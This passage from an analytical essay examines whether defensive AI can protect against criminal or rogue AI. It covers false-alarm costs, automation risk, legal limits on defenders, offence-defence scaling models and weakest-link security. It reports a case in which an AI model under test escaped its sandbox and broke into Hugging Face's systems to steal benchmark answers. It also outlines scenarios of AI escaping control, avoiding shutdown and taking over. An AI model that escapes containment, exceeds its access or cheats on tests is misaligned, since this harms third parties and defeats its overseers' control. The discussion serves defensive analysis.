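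If people spend ten minutes checking each alarm, the company needs about 168 hours of work a day, or 21 people working eight-hour shifts. If the company instead lets the AI act on every alarm, the AI will interrupt about 1,000 harmless activities a day.

Whether that is acceptable depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Let p be the probability that an alarm is real, L the loss from an attack that nobody stops, and c the cost of blocking something harmless. Automatic blocking is worthwhile when

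p × L > (1 − p) × c.

With p at about 1%, blocking is worthwhile only if an attack costs more than roughly 100 times as much as a mistaken block. If the company makes 1,000 mistaken blocks a day and each costs $200 in lost work, it loses $200,000 a day. Stopping ten attacks that would have cost $10,000 each saves only $100,000, so the company would do better to leave blocking off. If each attack would have cost $50,000, blocking saves $500,000, more than the mistaken blocks cost.

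The company could also reduce the cost of each mistaken block. Banks can block suspicious card payments automatically because a customer can usually confirm a payment by phone within a minute. If a mistaken block cost $5 instead of $200, false alarms would cost $5,000 a day, and automatic blocking would save more than it cost even against the smaller attacks.

A second detector could help too. If it were equally accurate and its mistakes were independent of the first one's, using it to check only the 1,010 alarms would leave about ten real attacks and one false alarm. But detectors tend to make the same mistakes. Almost any system would flag a nurse who logs in from abroad at three in the morning. If the second detector repeated half of the first one's mistakes, about 500 false alarms would remain. An attacker can also trigger false alarms on purpose to exhaust the staff.

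### Which actions to automate

Chismon offers five criteria for judging how risky it is to automate a defensive task: reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. They might be used, for example, to distinguish an AI that summarises reports of new threats for a human analyst from one that rewrites a hospital's firewall rules without human approval. Chismon recommends starting with low-risk uses, including the summarising of threat reports.

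| Criterion | Summarising threat reports | Rewriting firewall rules |
|---|---|---|
| Reach: how many systems can the AI affect? | None directly | Every machine on the network |
| Impact: how much harm could a mistake do? | The analyst overlooks a threat | Doctors lose access to patient records |
| Criticality: how essential are the systems? | The analyst could work without summaries | Patients depend on them |
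| Predictability: can staff foresee what the AI will do? | Largely, since it only writes text | Less well, since one rule can affect many services |
| Reversibility: can staff undo a mistake? | Yes, by reading the original reports | They can restore the rules but not the lost hours |

Most useful defensive work falls between these two cases. Disconnecting a single laptop for half an hour affects little, and staff can easily undo it. A hospital could allow the AI to do that in advance and still require a person's approval before it disconnects a main server. The hospital would also need to cap the number of laptops the AI can disconnect, because an attacker who could trick it into disconnecting one might be able to trick it into disconnecting all of them.

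Other governments give similar advice. ASD (2026) tells organisations to start with clearly defined, lower-risk uses before giving AI agents more freedom, to limit each agent's permissions to what its task requires, and to keep human approval for high-impact actions. The American NSA, which published joint guidance on AI agents with the NCSC and other agencies, recommends introducing agents step by step, with close monitoring and someone clearly accountable for each deployment.

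The NCSC is building a defence that would eventually need much more freedom than this. According to Computer Weekly, the agency first announced the project, called Cyber Shield, in April 2026 and is developing it with Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The project aims to build AI that can find and repair weaknesses "at machine speed". Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Touts National Scale, AI-Powered “Cyber Shield” for Defense* describes "red" agents that look for weaknesses and "blue" agents that defend against threats in real time. Teiss' *NCSC unveils AI-powered 'Cyber Shield' initiative for UK cyber defence* says organisations across the country would be able to adopt approved tools and share intelligence about attacks.

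Chismon's criteria suggest caution about such a plan, because a tool that works on government networks and critical infrastructure has enormous reach, and those systems are among the most critical in the country. If many organisations use the same approved tool, a single mistake could affect them all at once, as the CrowdStrike update did. But a shared tool lets the government pay for careful testing that a small hospital could never afford alone.

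The NCSC is going ahead because it considers waiting dangerous too. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the agency expects attackers to be able to run fully autonomous attacks soon, from the first break-in to the final damage. If such an attack took ten minutes to spread from a laptop to the main servers, and the person on call took thirty minutes to approve a response, the response would come too late to protect the servers. Chismon's requirement that a person weigh each action would then make the defence safe but useless against the fastest attacks.

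Chismon admits that nobody has yet worked out how to make autonomous defensive actions safe enough to deploy, and the NCSC plans to publish a research agenda on the problem. A partnership between the NCSC and the same government department has also been testing advanced models in the government's own cyber defence, and describes this work in its case study *When AI Leaves the Lab*. Chismon advises organisations to keep improving their security "the traditional way" until the research succeeds.

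### What the law allows a defender to do

A criminal's AI or a rogue AI can steal money, blackmail people and break into computers to gain more computing power. A lawful defender can't do these things, because the people or institutions that own a defensive AI answer for what it does, so it can act only where they are allowed to act. How much of a disadvantage this is depends on the form the defender takes.

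Suppose a rogue AI is attacking a hospital from rented computers in three foreign countries, and a private security company is using AI to defend the hospital. The hospital's permission allows the company to block the attack and clean up the hospital's own machines, but the company is not allowed to break into the foreign computers to shut the rogue AI down. In the United States, for example, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act generally forbids unauthorised access to someone else's computer, with no general exception for victims who strike back.

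A police force with its own AI has wider powers and, with a warrant, could seize a computer in its own country. But it normally needs evidence of a crime, and it has no authority abroad, so in this case it would have to ask three foreign governments for help. It would also have trouble acting against an AI that gained power legally, for instance by persuading people to put it in charge of companies and ministries.

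An army could act abroad, but it would have to follow the law of war, and most democracies tightly restrict the use of soldiers against their own citizens. Destroying a data centre in a foreign country could be an act of war, even if that country's government did not know what was running there. The government might retaliate, so defending against an AI could start a war between states.

A security service could try to disable the foreign computers secretly, and it may have legal authority at home to do so. The operation would probably still break the law of the country where the computers are. If that country discovered it, the same kind of escalation could follow, with less trust on both sides.

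The last possibility is an AI that takes over the functions of a state, or advises a head of government so closely that it effectively does so. Such a sovereign AI could use every lawful power of the state, including those of the police, the army and the security services. It still could not lawfully ignore the constitution or rule other countries, and it would need either supervision by elected leaders or some democratic mandate of its own. This form reduces the legal handicap the most, but it would also do the most harm if the AI were misaligned or its operators captured it.

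What a defender may legally do also depends on the attitude of the attacking AI's owner. A company that has lost control of its AI will probably agree to let others stop the AI, which removes many of the legal obstacles. But if the owner wants the AI to take power, or sincerely believes that it is harmless, a private defender would have no right to interfere, and the police could do so only with legal grounds.

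Governments could change these rules, for instance by letting licensed defenders disable any computer taking part in a serious attack. But if the defenders relied on a detector like the one in the false-alarm example, they would disable a great many innocent people's machines. Criminals would also have a strong reason to pose as licensed defenders or to subvert them.

The reply to this pessimism is that lawful defenders have advantages that a rogue AI lacks. They can raise money openly, hire staff, sign contracts and warn the public through trusted channels. They can also ask for help from the companies that own the world's data centres, networks and power supplies. A rogue AI has to hide, and every theft or bribe risks exposing it.

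Physical control is especially valuable. In the hospital example, nobody has to hack the rented computers if the companies that own them agree to switch them off. Cloud companies' contracts generally let them suspend customers who attack others, so they can often act without a court order. The law also does little to restrict hardening, backups and detection on one's own network. A defence that doesn't depend on counterattacks therefore avoids much of the legal handicap.

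These advantages take time to use, though. Defenders first have to find out which computers the AI is using and who owns them, and a police request to another country can take months. Companies and governments can shorten the delay by agreeing in advance whom to call and what evidence is enough. Physical control also weakens if a rogue AI spreads to thousands of stolen machines in many countries, or if society comes to depend so heavily on the machines that nobody dares switch them off.

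### The intrusion at Hugging Face

An incident in July 2026 involved several of these problems. In *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, Willison (2026) describes how OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of an unreleased model with its safeguards switched off. The model broke out of its isolated environment and then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers, to steal the test answers.

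By the time Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, it had recognised that AI agents were behind the attack, but it did not know which model they used. The owner was not publicly identified until 21 July, when OpenAI announced that the attack had come from its own test and that the two companies were working together on the response. One of a lawful defender's main advantages is that it can cooperate with the attacking AI's owner, but here that was possible only after somebody had identified the owner.

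OpenAI writes in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it first treated the incident mainly as a security problem. As it learned more, it concluded that its models had resorted to "misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks", and that the main cause was a very capable research model used only internally. It describes the intrusion as the most severe activity of this kind that it has found from its models. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) discusses, among other topics, difficult tasks that gave a model no safe way out, tampering with infrastructure, and how far OpenAI's safeguards covered its internal tests.

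Willison connects the test with ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an AI has to turn a known software flaw into a working attack. The best model in the original study, Claude Mythos Preview, succeeded on only 157. A model under pressure to do well on such a test could score much higher by cheating. OpenAI's model did so without being given a hostile goal, just as Schneier's imagined engine-tuning AI could cheat on an emissions test without being told to.

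This is direct evidence for the worry about circularity. A leading developer tested how dangerous its model was, and the test itself harmed another company. Developers of defensive AI would face the same risk, because they can't find out whether an AI can stop skilled attackers without testing it on realistic attacks. Martin reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reached real-world systems during security tests that summer. In most cases they got in by basic means, such as exposed passwords or keys, so ordinary security measures could have prevented many of these intrusions.

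Companies restrict their commercial AI models to stop criminals from using them for hacking, but these restrictions reportedly got in the way of the people investigating the Hugging Face intrusion. This could happen because an investigator who asks a model what the intruder's code does is sending much the same request as a criminal who wants to reuse it. The intruding model, meanwhile, was working without its usual restrictions. Willison calls the incident the strongest case yet that unequal access to AI models is making software harder to secure.

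One incident can't show how often safeguards hinder defenders, and removing safeguards for everybody would also help attackers. It would be better for AI companies to verify the identity of security teams and give them less restricted models, as Anthropic did when it offered Mythos Preview to selected partners. Security teams would need to arrange this before an attack, since an investigator can't wait days for approval while an intruder is active. Small organisations are the most likely to miss out on this access. They could instead keep an openly available model ready on their own computers, which would also let them examine stolen passwords and private data without sending them to another company. However, that model may be less capable than the one used in the attack.

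## Whether more, stronger or earlier defensive AI is enough to win

Defensive AI could still lose even if developers build systems that people can trust and organisations are free to use them. People who expect it to win tend to argue that defenders will have more AI than attackers, that defence gains the advantage once both sides are strong enough, or that defenders will have the best AI first.

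### The argument from numbers

The argument from numbers is associated with Yann LeCun, a former chief AI scientist at Meta who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio. When The Hub (2023) asked him about people who might use AI to do horrible things, he answered that societies have always had countermeasures against such people. He argued that good people will have more powerful AI because they are "considerably more numerous and well-funded". He gave the example of social media companies, which already use AI to take down terrorist propaganda.

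In January 2024 LeCun told TIME that if an AI behaved badly, whether because of poor design or because someone wanted it to dominate others, smarter, good AIs would take it down, much as police forces and armies deal with human aggressors. He described this as "my good AI against your bad AI". In support, he argued in March 2024 on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*) that progress will be gradual, so nobody will switch on a superhuman AI in a world that has nothing to oppose it. He also said that news of breakthroughs travels fast, and that other researchers reproduced AlphaGo, the program that beat top professionals at the board game Go, within three months.

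If advances spread that quickly, neither attackers nor defenders will get far ahead. Defenders would have to win mainly by having more AI, which only works if they can use it where the attacks happen. Suppose there are a million AI agents in the world and 99% of them are good. A gang with the other 10,000 can aim them all at one hospital, which may have ten agents of its own. The remaining 989,990 good agents are guarding other things. Corsi and colleagues similarly argue that exploiting an existing weakness usually takes less coordination than defending everything.

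Having more defenders helps more when they share what they learn. If one good agent finds a flaw and the software's maker fixes it, all the others benefit. LeCun's comparison with the police also has some merit, because officers from all over town can respond to one burglary. But they usually arrive after the burglary, which is good enough only because a burglary leaves the town intact.

TIME's interviewer objected that police and armies have a monopoly on the use of force, but would have no such monopoly over AI that anyone can download. LeCun replied that American police have a legal monopoly even though many people own extremely powerful weapons. This example isn't very reassuring, because he also said that guns are a much bigger danger to North Americans than AI is.

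In his 2024 essay *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, Bengio answers the argument that the good AIs would win because there are more good people. He points out that an owner's goodwill does not guarantee that the AI will behave well. An AI with a harmless goal may find that it can pursue that goal better by gaining power or avoiding being switched off.

This matters even more if many owners use the same AI. Suppose 100 hospitals each run an AI that has a 1% chance of turning hostile. If they all developed their AIs separately, we would expect about one to turn hostile, and the other 99 could help stop it. If they all run the same model, they share any hidden fault, so there is a 99% chance that none turns hostile and a 1% chance that all do, in which case having so many supposedly good AIs makes things worse.

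LeCun wants people to have a wide variety of AI systems, mainly because he fears that a few companies will control what everyone reads. He made this case in a speech at the United Nations, where he also called the dangers of misuse "very widely overstated" (transcript in Belshaw, 2026, *On the importance of Open Source AI*). Variety would make a shared fault less likely, but the project he promoted in the speech would train one global model for countries and companies to adapt, so a fault in the original might survive in many of the versions.

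The Hugging Face intrusion is some evidence for Bengio's side, because OpenAI's model attacked another company even though OpenAI is among the best-funded AI developers in the world and meant no harm. LeCun says he has "zero concerns" about such incidents (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). He calls them "totally preventable" and blames the leaky, badly designed environments in which companies test their agents. He may well be right about the cause.

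Bengio's other answer is that attackers choose how to attack. A rogue AI could pick a route that favours offence, such as developing a pathogen in secret and releasing it before anyone has a treatment. The good AIs might be far more numerous and still lose, because their numbers would not make up for the lost time. Bengio claims only that nobody can be sure rogue AIs would lose such a contest. LeCun's argument therefore cannot guarantee that the defenders would win, although more defensive AI would still help against many other routes of attack.

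### What happens when both sides get stronger

AI is likely to make attackers and defenders stronger at the same time. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe, then at Oxford, worked out what happens when both sides' investments grow but the ratio between them stays fixed. They found that in land invasions and in attacks using unknown software flaws, this growth first helps the attacker and later the defender.

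To picture the invasion model, suppose a border has ten places where an army could cross, and the defender doesn't know which one the attacker will choose. The attacker loses two soldiers for every defender it meets, and no more than 10,000 soldiers can usefully fight in one place.

With 10,000 soldiers on each side, the defender puts 1,000 at each of the ten crossings. The attacker sends everyone to one crossing, loses 2,000 soldiers and gets 8,000 through. With 30,000 on each side, the defender has 3,000 at each crossing. The attacker can send 10,000 to each of three crossings and get 4,000 through at each, or 12,000 in total. With 50,000 on each side, the defender has 5,000 at each crossing. That is enough to stop 10,000 attackers, the most that fit at one crossing, so the attacker can't break through anywhere.

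Garfinkel and Dafoe mention the Maginot Line as a historical parallel. It fortified part of France's eastern border but did not extend along the border with Belgium, partly because of the cost, and Germany took advantage of the gap in 1940. If both countries had had twice the resources, France might have closed the gap.

The same thing can happen with software flaws. Suppose a program has 1,000 flaws. The attacker finds each one with probability x, and the defender independently finds and fixes each one first, also with probability x. The attacker can use only the flaws that it finds and the defender misses. On average there are

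1,000 × x × (1 − x)

of these.

| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Flaws the attacker finds | Flaws the attacker can use |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | about 10 |
| 10% | 100 | 90 |
| 50% | 500 | 250 |
| 90% | 900 | 90 |
| 99% | 990 | about 10 |

The defender is worst off when both sides are moderately good at finding flaws, because the attacker then finds many that the defender has missed. If each side finds only 1% of the flaws, the attacker has few to use. If each finds 99%, the defender has already fixed most of the flaws the attacker finds.

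The two sides don't have to be equally good. If the attacker finds a share *a* of the 1,000 flaws and the defender fixes a share *d*, the attacker can use 1,000 × *a* × (1 − *d*) of them. If the defender fixes 99%, an attacker who finds 50% has only five usable flaws, and an attacker who finds them all has ten.

Better AI tools could therefore make software less safe for a while and then much safer. This fits Schneier and Raghavan's expectation that defence will probably gain the edge eventually, but that some bad years may come first. A rise in attacks after a new model comes out would not show that defence is losing in the long run, because it might only mean that both sides are moving from 10% to 50%.

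It is hard to know where a given program is on this curve, because nobody knows how many flaws it has. One clue is how often separate searches find the same flaw. In 2005 the security researcher Eric Rescorla argued that attackers rarely rediscover the flaws that defenders find, and concluded that more searching would mostly help attackers. Garfinkel and Dafoe cite a 2017 RAND study that supports his claim about rediscovery, though not conclusively. In their model, more searching mostly helps attackers at low levels of effort, but not once defenders find most of the flaws.

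A software maker could use the same clue to estimate how many flaws its own software has. Suppose one search finds 100 flaws and a second, independent search finds 80, of which 20 were also in the first list. The first search caught a quarter of the flaws in the second list, so it probably caught about a quarter of all the flaws, which would make the total roughly 400. The true number is likely higher, because some flaws are so obscure that neither search had much chance of finding them.

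### Why the late recovery might not come

The recovery at the bottom of the table depends on assumptions that may be false. Garfinkel and Dafoe assume that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated, that nobody adds new flaws, and that the number of discoveries rises in proportion to effort until there is nothing left to find.

If the two sides' discoveries are related, the defender usually benefits. AI tools may resemble one another more than human experts do, and so find the same flaws. If both sides always get the same result on half of the flaws, and their results on the rest are independent, the peak in the table falls from 250 usable flaws to 125. But an attacker who knows which tool the defender uses can look where that tool does badly. In the worst case, if each side finds 50% of the flaws, the attacker would find exactly the 500 that the defender missed.

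New flaws are a more serious problem because they keep the contest from ending. Suppose a company's programmers add 100 flaws a month and each side quickly finds 90% of them. The defender misses ten, and the attacker finds nine of those, so the attacker gets nine usable flaws every month. If AI lets the company write three times as much code of the same quality, the attacker gets 27. Garfinkel and Dafoe expect defence to have a decisive advantage in the long run only if defenders find large majorities of their flaws faster than new ones appear.

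Effort is also likely to have diminishing returns, since people find the easy flaws first. Diminishing returns delay the recovery but don't prevent it. If each side finds half of the flaws it has left to find every month, the attacker has 250 usable flaws after one month and about eight after seven.

The model also treats a flaw as fixed once the defender finds it. In practice, somebody has to write a repair and everybody has to install it. Suppose both sides find 99% of the flaws, but users install only 80% of the repairs in time. This fixes only about 79% of the flaws, and the attacker can use about 206 flaws instead of ten. Nearly all of the late recovery disappears, even though the defender's AI finds almost every flaw.

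Garfinkel and Dafoe also give a more general account, which treats any defence as a set of points that an attacker might strike. They list four conditions that together produce the pattern, though it can also arise without them:

- The defender can hold any point that it defends as fully as possible.
- With enough investment, the defender can defend every point that fully.
- With less investment, there will probably be at least one point where the attacker is much stronger.
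- The attack fails if every point holds, and achieves something if any point gives way.

Missile defence probably fails the second condition. Suppose a warship fires two interceptors at each incoming missile, and each interceptor has a 70% chance of hitting. A missile gets past both with probability 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%. If the enemy fires ten missiles and the ship fires 20 interceptors, 0.9 missiles get through on average. If both sides fire ten times as many, nine get through. To let through fewer than one of the 100 missiles on average, the ship would need four interceptors for each missile, or 400 in all.

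Enough interceptors would stop everything, but long before there were that many, they would get in each other's way and might hit one another. Growth on both sides therefore keeps helping the attacker. Garfinkel and Dafoe think drones might do better because drones can hover, coordinate and stop several attackers in turn, but they consider this far from certain.

They name phishing, pathogens and terrorism as cases for others to study, so their model doesn't establish whether defence would recover there. The main question for each is whether defenders could ever cover all the points an attacker might strike. A company can at least count its lines of code, but it is much less clear what a complete list of ways to deceive a person would look like.

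### What a head start is worth

Defenders would be better off if they got through the dangerous middle of the table before attackers reached it. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain why this might be possible. Training a model to a given standard keeps getting cheaper because chips and the methods for using them keep improving. Training a model to classify the images in a standard test with 93% accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021.

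As training costs fall, more people can afford a given AI ability, and anyone who keeps spending the same amount gets a better model. Pilz and colleagues call these the access effect and the performance effect. Suppose a model that can attack power grids costs $1 billion to train today, and the cost falls by 90% every two years. A large AI company can afford it now, and a criminal group with $10 million will be able to afford it in four years. By then, the company's $1 billion will buy a model that would cost $100 billion to train today.

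The company can therefore stay ahead even though the criminals keep improving. It can use its first model to find weaknesses in power grids, spend four years helping people fix them, and then search for more with a better model. In the 1,000-flaw example, if the defender fixes 90% and the attacker finds 50%, the attacker has 50 usable flaws, compared with 250 if the defender fixes only 50%.

Rich developers can also run their models on a larger scale, which Pilz and colleagues note would help defenders even if the attacker's model were just as good. A company that can run a million copies can check a thousand times as much code as a gang with a thousand copies. They add that a small lead can be a large advantage when one side gains only by beating the other, as in high-speed share trading. This may also apply to the direct contests between AI intruders and AI defenders described earlier.

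These advantages last only as long as the lead does, and they help only defenders who can finish in time. Anthropic gave selected organisations such a lead by restricting early access to Claude Mythos Preview. Suppose attackers get an equally good model after nine months. A browser maker that needs three months to fix the flaws in its browser and update everyone's phone has plenty of time, but a hospital that replaces its infusion pumps every ten years is unlikely to replace them before then.

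The lead can also vanish suddenly. A spy might steal the model, or its developer might publish it for anyone to download, which the developer can't undo. LeCun told TIME that opening AI up as widely as possible would speed up progress so much that the "bad guys" would always trail. Openness helps defenders who could never afford to train their own model. But attackers can download an open model on the same day, so defenders can keep a lead only by using it better or running more copies.

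The leading developer is also the one most likely to be the first to lose control of a dangerous AI. Pilz and colleagues expect dangerous abilities, including the ability to evade human control, to appear first in the biggest spenders' models. If the world's most capable model goes rogue, defenders have no head start over it, because all their other models are weaker. The agent that broke into Hugging Face was running on an unreleased model, so the company could not have bought the same model to defend itself.

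Even a secure lead may stop being useful if the task has a performance ceiling, beyond which a better model makes little practical difference. Models for reading handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, so a company with a much better one today would gain almost nothing. Once the leader reaches the ceiling, everyone else can catch up.

How much it hurts defenders when attackers catch up depends on the share of flaws that defenders can fix. Suppose there are 1,000 flaws. If defenders can fix 99% of them, catching up hardly matters, because even an attacker who finds every flaw can use only ten. If defenders can fix only 80%, because the rest are in old machines that nobody can update, an attacker who finds half of the flaws can use 100, and one who catches up and finds 99% can use 198. Better AI would not help these defenders much, and they would have to replace the machines.

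Some tasks may also favour offence so strongly that a better model can't make up for it. For example, Pilz and colleagues suggest that a very capable protein predictor might not easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker one, because designing a cure is a different problem from designing the agent. They conclude that governments should watch for abilities that favour offence this strongly and be ready to restrict their spread, since a lead in defence may not be enough.

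### The historical record

History may make all of this seem too pessimistic. Tabarrok (2023) argues in *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes* that people have often expected new technology to upset the balance, but that it very rarely has.

The cost of computing has fallen by a factor of about ten million since the 1970s, and anyone with a phone now has computing power that large companies once lacked. Yet cyberattacks have neither disappeared nor become overwhelming. The American military's cybersecurity budget grew by about 4% a year from 1980 to 2020, faster than the economy but roughly what one would expect as more of the economy moved online. The cost of reading a human genome has fallen about a millionfold without any noticeable rise in biological attacks. The share of people who die in war each year varied greatly between 1400 and 2013 but had almost no long-term trend, even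 though armies went from swords and horses to tanks and aircraft.

Tabarrok tentatively suggests that the balance between offence and defence is stable because every attacker also has to defend. An invader has to hold the land it takes, and hackers have to protect their own computers. A technology that makes attacking easier therefore creates problems for attackers too. Defenders also spend more when they have more to lose. If cheap drones could destroy a warship worth billions, the navy would spend millions to stop them.

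The claim that the offence-defence balance rarely changes is a useful warning against assuming that AI must favour offence just because it is powerful. Cullen (2024) agrees in *Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"* that the claim bears on a central disagreement over whether humanity could defend itself against a misaligned AI that invents new weapons.

Deaths in war are a poor measure of the balance between offence and defence, however. In the First World War, machine guns and barbed wire gave defenders a large advantage on land, and millions of soldiers died anyway. The death rate also depends on how many wars people fight, how long they last and how large the armies are. A rate for whole populations also doesn't show changes in what individuals can do. One person with a modern rifle or a bomb can kill far more people than one person with a sword, even if wars between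 states are no deadlier.

Long averages are also weak evidence about the risk of rare disasters. Suppose that in every year since 1400 there had been a 0.1% chance of a war that ended civilisation. Humanity would still have had about a 54% chance of reaching 2013 without one. At the same annual risk, the chance of such a war in the following century would be nearly 10%. A disaster that killed everyone could never appear in the historical record we study, because no one would be left to study it.

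The most important objection is that the data come from conflicts between people. Nearly every army in history wanted something from the land it attacked and hoped to live there or trade with its people afterwards. An AI that did not care whether humans survived would not need to keep the land habitable or the population alive. Its conflict with us might be more like people's conflict with the buffalo, or with a rainforest they want to clear.

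LeCun, on the Lex Fridman Podcast, and Bengio both attribute the rarity of biological attacks to the danger that such weapons pose to the people who use them. If they are right, the small number of attacks is better evidence of human attackers' restraint, which a rogue AI might not share, than of strong defences.

History is therefore better evidence about criminals and states with AI than about rogue AI. States and most criminals will still want to survive and to leave something worth taking, so the habits and defences that have limited their attacks may continue to work. If an attacker wants neither, defenders would have to rely on physically preventing it from doing harm, for instance by keeping it away from the systems that control nuclear weapons.

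## Why one undefended route can defeat a whole defence

Keeping a rogue AI away from nuclear weapons would close one attack route. The same AI might still release a pathogen, shut down power grids or talk people into acting for it, and defenders would have to block those routes too. A very good defence becomes much less reliable when it has to hold in many places at once.

### The arithmetic of many routes

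Suppose that attackers succeed on route *i* with probability pᵢ in a given year, and that what happens on one route doesn't affect the others. All *n* routes then hold with probability

(1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ).

If a defence has ten independent routes to protect and each has a 99% chance of holding in a given year, the chance that all ten hold is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90.4%. The chance that at least one fails is 9.6% a year. Over ten years the defence has to hold 100 times, and the chance of at least one failure rises to 63%. In October 1984 the IRA bombed the Brighton hotel where Margaret Thatcher was staying, and she survived. The IRA said afterwards that it had to be lucky only once, while she would have to be lucky always.

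To bring the total risk back down to 1% a year, a defender with ten routes would need to cut each route's chance of failure to about 0.1% a year. With 100 routes, each chance would have to be 0.01%. Each new route therefore raises the standard that all the old ones have to meet, and a route missing from the defender's list may have no protection.

These numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that somebody attacks every route every year. An attacker who can make only one attempt is usually less likely to succeed, unless they know which route is weakest.

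### Why averages mislead

Suppose nine of the ten routes fail 1% of the time and the tenth fails 20% of the time. An attacker who picks a route at random succeeds 2.9% of the time, which is the average failure rate. An attacker who knows which route is weakest succeeds 20% of the time, and one who can try all ten succeeds 27% of the time.

A government that judged its progress by the average could waste a lot of money. Halving the risk on the nine strong routes would lower the average to 2.45%, but the well-informed attacker would still succeed 20% of the time. Halving the risk on the weak route instead would lower that attacker's chance of success to 10%.

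In *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, Brown and Cox (2011) argue that methods designed for natural hazards and equipment failures go wrong when applied to terrorism, because terrorists look for the weakest target. In their main example, attack A has a 30% chance of working and attack B has a 60% chance, and either would kill a million people. The defender can cut the deaths to 100,000 at one target, or to 200,000 at each. Guarding B seems best because B is more likely to work.

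But suppose the attacker can find out in advance whether B would work. There is a 60% chance that it would, in which case the attacker uses it. Otherwise the attacker switches to A, which works 30% of the time. Guarding only B then saves 540,000 lives on average, while splitting the protection saves 576,000. Brown and Cox conclude that defenders should hedge against what an attacker may learn by choosing the protection that does best in the worst plausible case.

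They also suggest that better-informed attackers may be less of a threat, because they will call off attacks that would have failed. Scouting does reduce the number of attacks, but in this example it makes successful ones more common. An attacker who can't scout chooses B and succeeds 60% of the time, while one who can scout both targets finds a workable attack 72% of the time. Cheap AI could make scouting much easier. In the example with ten routes, an attacker who could secretly test all of them would have a 27% chance of finding a way in, and would need to launch only one real attack.

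### Weakest-link public goods

Economists have studied a similar problem since at least the 1980s. Hirshleifer's *From weakest-link to best-shot* (1983) describes public goods, which benefit everyone whether or not they helped to provide them. For some of these goods, the amount everyone receives is the smallest amount that anyone provides. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* applies this idea to computer security, using the example of a city wall that varies in height. The enemy climbs over the lowest point, so raising the wall anywhere else adds no protection.

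Hirshleifer predicted that people would neglect such a wall less than other public goods. Contributors to an ordinary public good can slack off and rely on everybody else, but whoever looks after the lowest stretch of the wall can't, because nobody else's work makes up for it. Harrison and Hirshleifer's experiments in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods* strongly confirmed this prediction. This is some reason for optimism about defences that many organisations share.

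Varian's model is less encouraging when protection costs some members more than others. Suppose ten hospitals share a network, a break-in would hurt all of them equally, and each unit of effort removes the same share of the remaining risk. Effort costs one hospital 20 times as much as it costs the others because its machines are old. If each hospital's risk depended only on its own effort, the nine modern hospitals would each cut theirs to 1%, but the old one would stop at 20%. On the shared network, an intruder can get in through the old hospital, so the other nine gain nothing by going below 20% and stop there too.

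In this example, the group would do best if everyone cut the risk to 2.9%. The old hospital would not pay for that by itself, so the others would have to help with the cost or the law would have to require it. Adding members makes matters worse, because a larger group is more likely to include one that finds protection very expensive. If protection costs every member the same, the number of members makes no difference.

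Varian also finds that making careless members pay for all the damage isn't enough, because members who expect full compensation have little reason to protect themselves, and the defence depends on everyone's effort. A better rule sets a minimum standard of care and makes members pay only if they fall short of it.

Defenders against future AI don't know how much protection is enough, which makes it difficult to set the minimum. *One bad apple spoils the barrel?* (Carlsson, Ek and Lange, 2024) reports laboratory experiments in which groups had to reach a target without knowing exactly where it was. This uncertainty did particular harm under the weakest-link rule, because others couldn't make up for one person's low contribution.

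### What it costs to defend every point

Paarporn and Marden (2026), in *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma*, give a formula for the cost of having to hold everywhere. It comes from the theory of Colonel Blotto games, in which two sides divide limited budgets among several contests and the bigger spender wins each one. In the version for security, the defender has to win all *n* contests and the attacker has to win only one. If the defender has a budget of X, the attacker has a budget of Y, and both play as well as possible, the defender succeeds with probability

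1 − nY / 2X

as long as X is at least nY. With a smaller budget the probability is X / 2nY, which is less than half.

A defender of *n* points has the same chance of success as a defender of one point whose opponent has *n* times as much money. If the attacker has $1 million, a defender of one point needs $5 million for a 90% chance of success. The same chance costs $50 million with ten points and $500 million with 100. The attacker's best strategy is to spend everything on one point chosen at random, while the defender has to protect every point equally.

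Only the ratio between the budgets matters in this formula, so doubling both changes nothing. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's invasion model, by contrast, defence recovers once both armies are large enough, because only a limited number of soldiers can fight at one crossing. Different attacks on the same hospital may follow different models. Once the hospital has repaired a software flaw, attackers can't exploit it again however much they spend, but a bigger bribe might still persuade an employee to give up a password.

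The formula also assumes that money spent on one point protects only that point, but many defences protect several at once. An air filter catches many different germs, and a software maker can repair a flaw once for all its customers. The formula should therefore count only the points that need separate protection, and defenders can reduce that number.

Defenders can sometimes arrange things so that the attacker has to succeed everywhere. Paarporn and Marden describe networks in which the defender needs only one working path between two places, so the attacker has to block every path. For example, if a hospital can call for help by telephone, radio or messenger, an attacker has to block all three to cut it off. Backups and other means of recovery can also let a defender survive a single failure.

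### The single domain theorem

Otto and SammyDMartin (2025) argue in *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* that if offence can win in just one domain, such as hacking, manipulating people or inventing new technology, and winning there is enough for an AI to take over, then "offense breaks defense in its entirety". They call this the single domain theorem.

The theorem is true almost by definition. If winning in one domain is enough to take over, an AI that wins there takes over, no matter how well the defence holds elsewhere. People can still dispute whether winning in any single domain is enough.

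Otto and SammyDMartin imagine an AI that escapes from its training environment and persuades someone to copy it onto a computer connected to a weapon of mass destruction. It fires the weapon and threatens to do so again unless people obey. The plan is short but requires success in several domains. The AI has to get out, win someone's trust and control the weapon, and governments have to give in instead of fighting back. A very deadly biological weapon, which they also mention, is a better example of how success in a single domain might be enough. They acknowledge that nobody knows how strong an AI's abilities in one domain would have to be.

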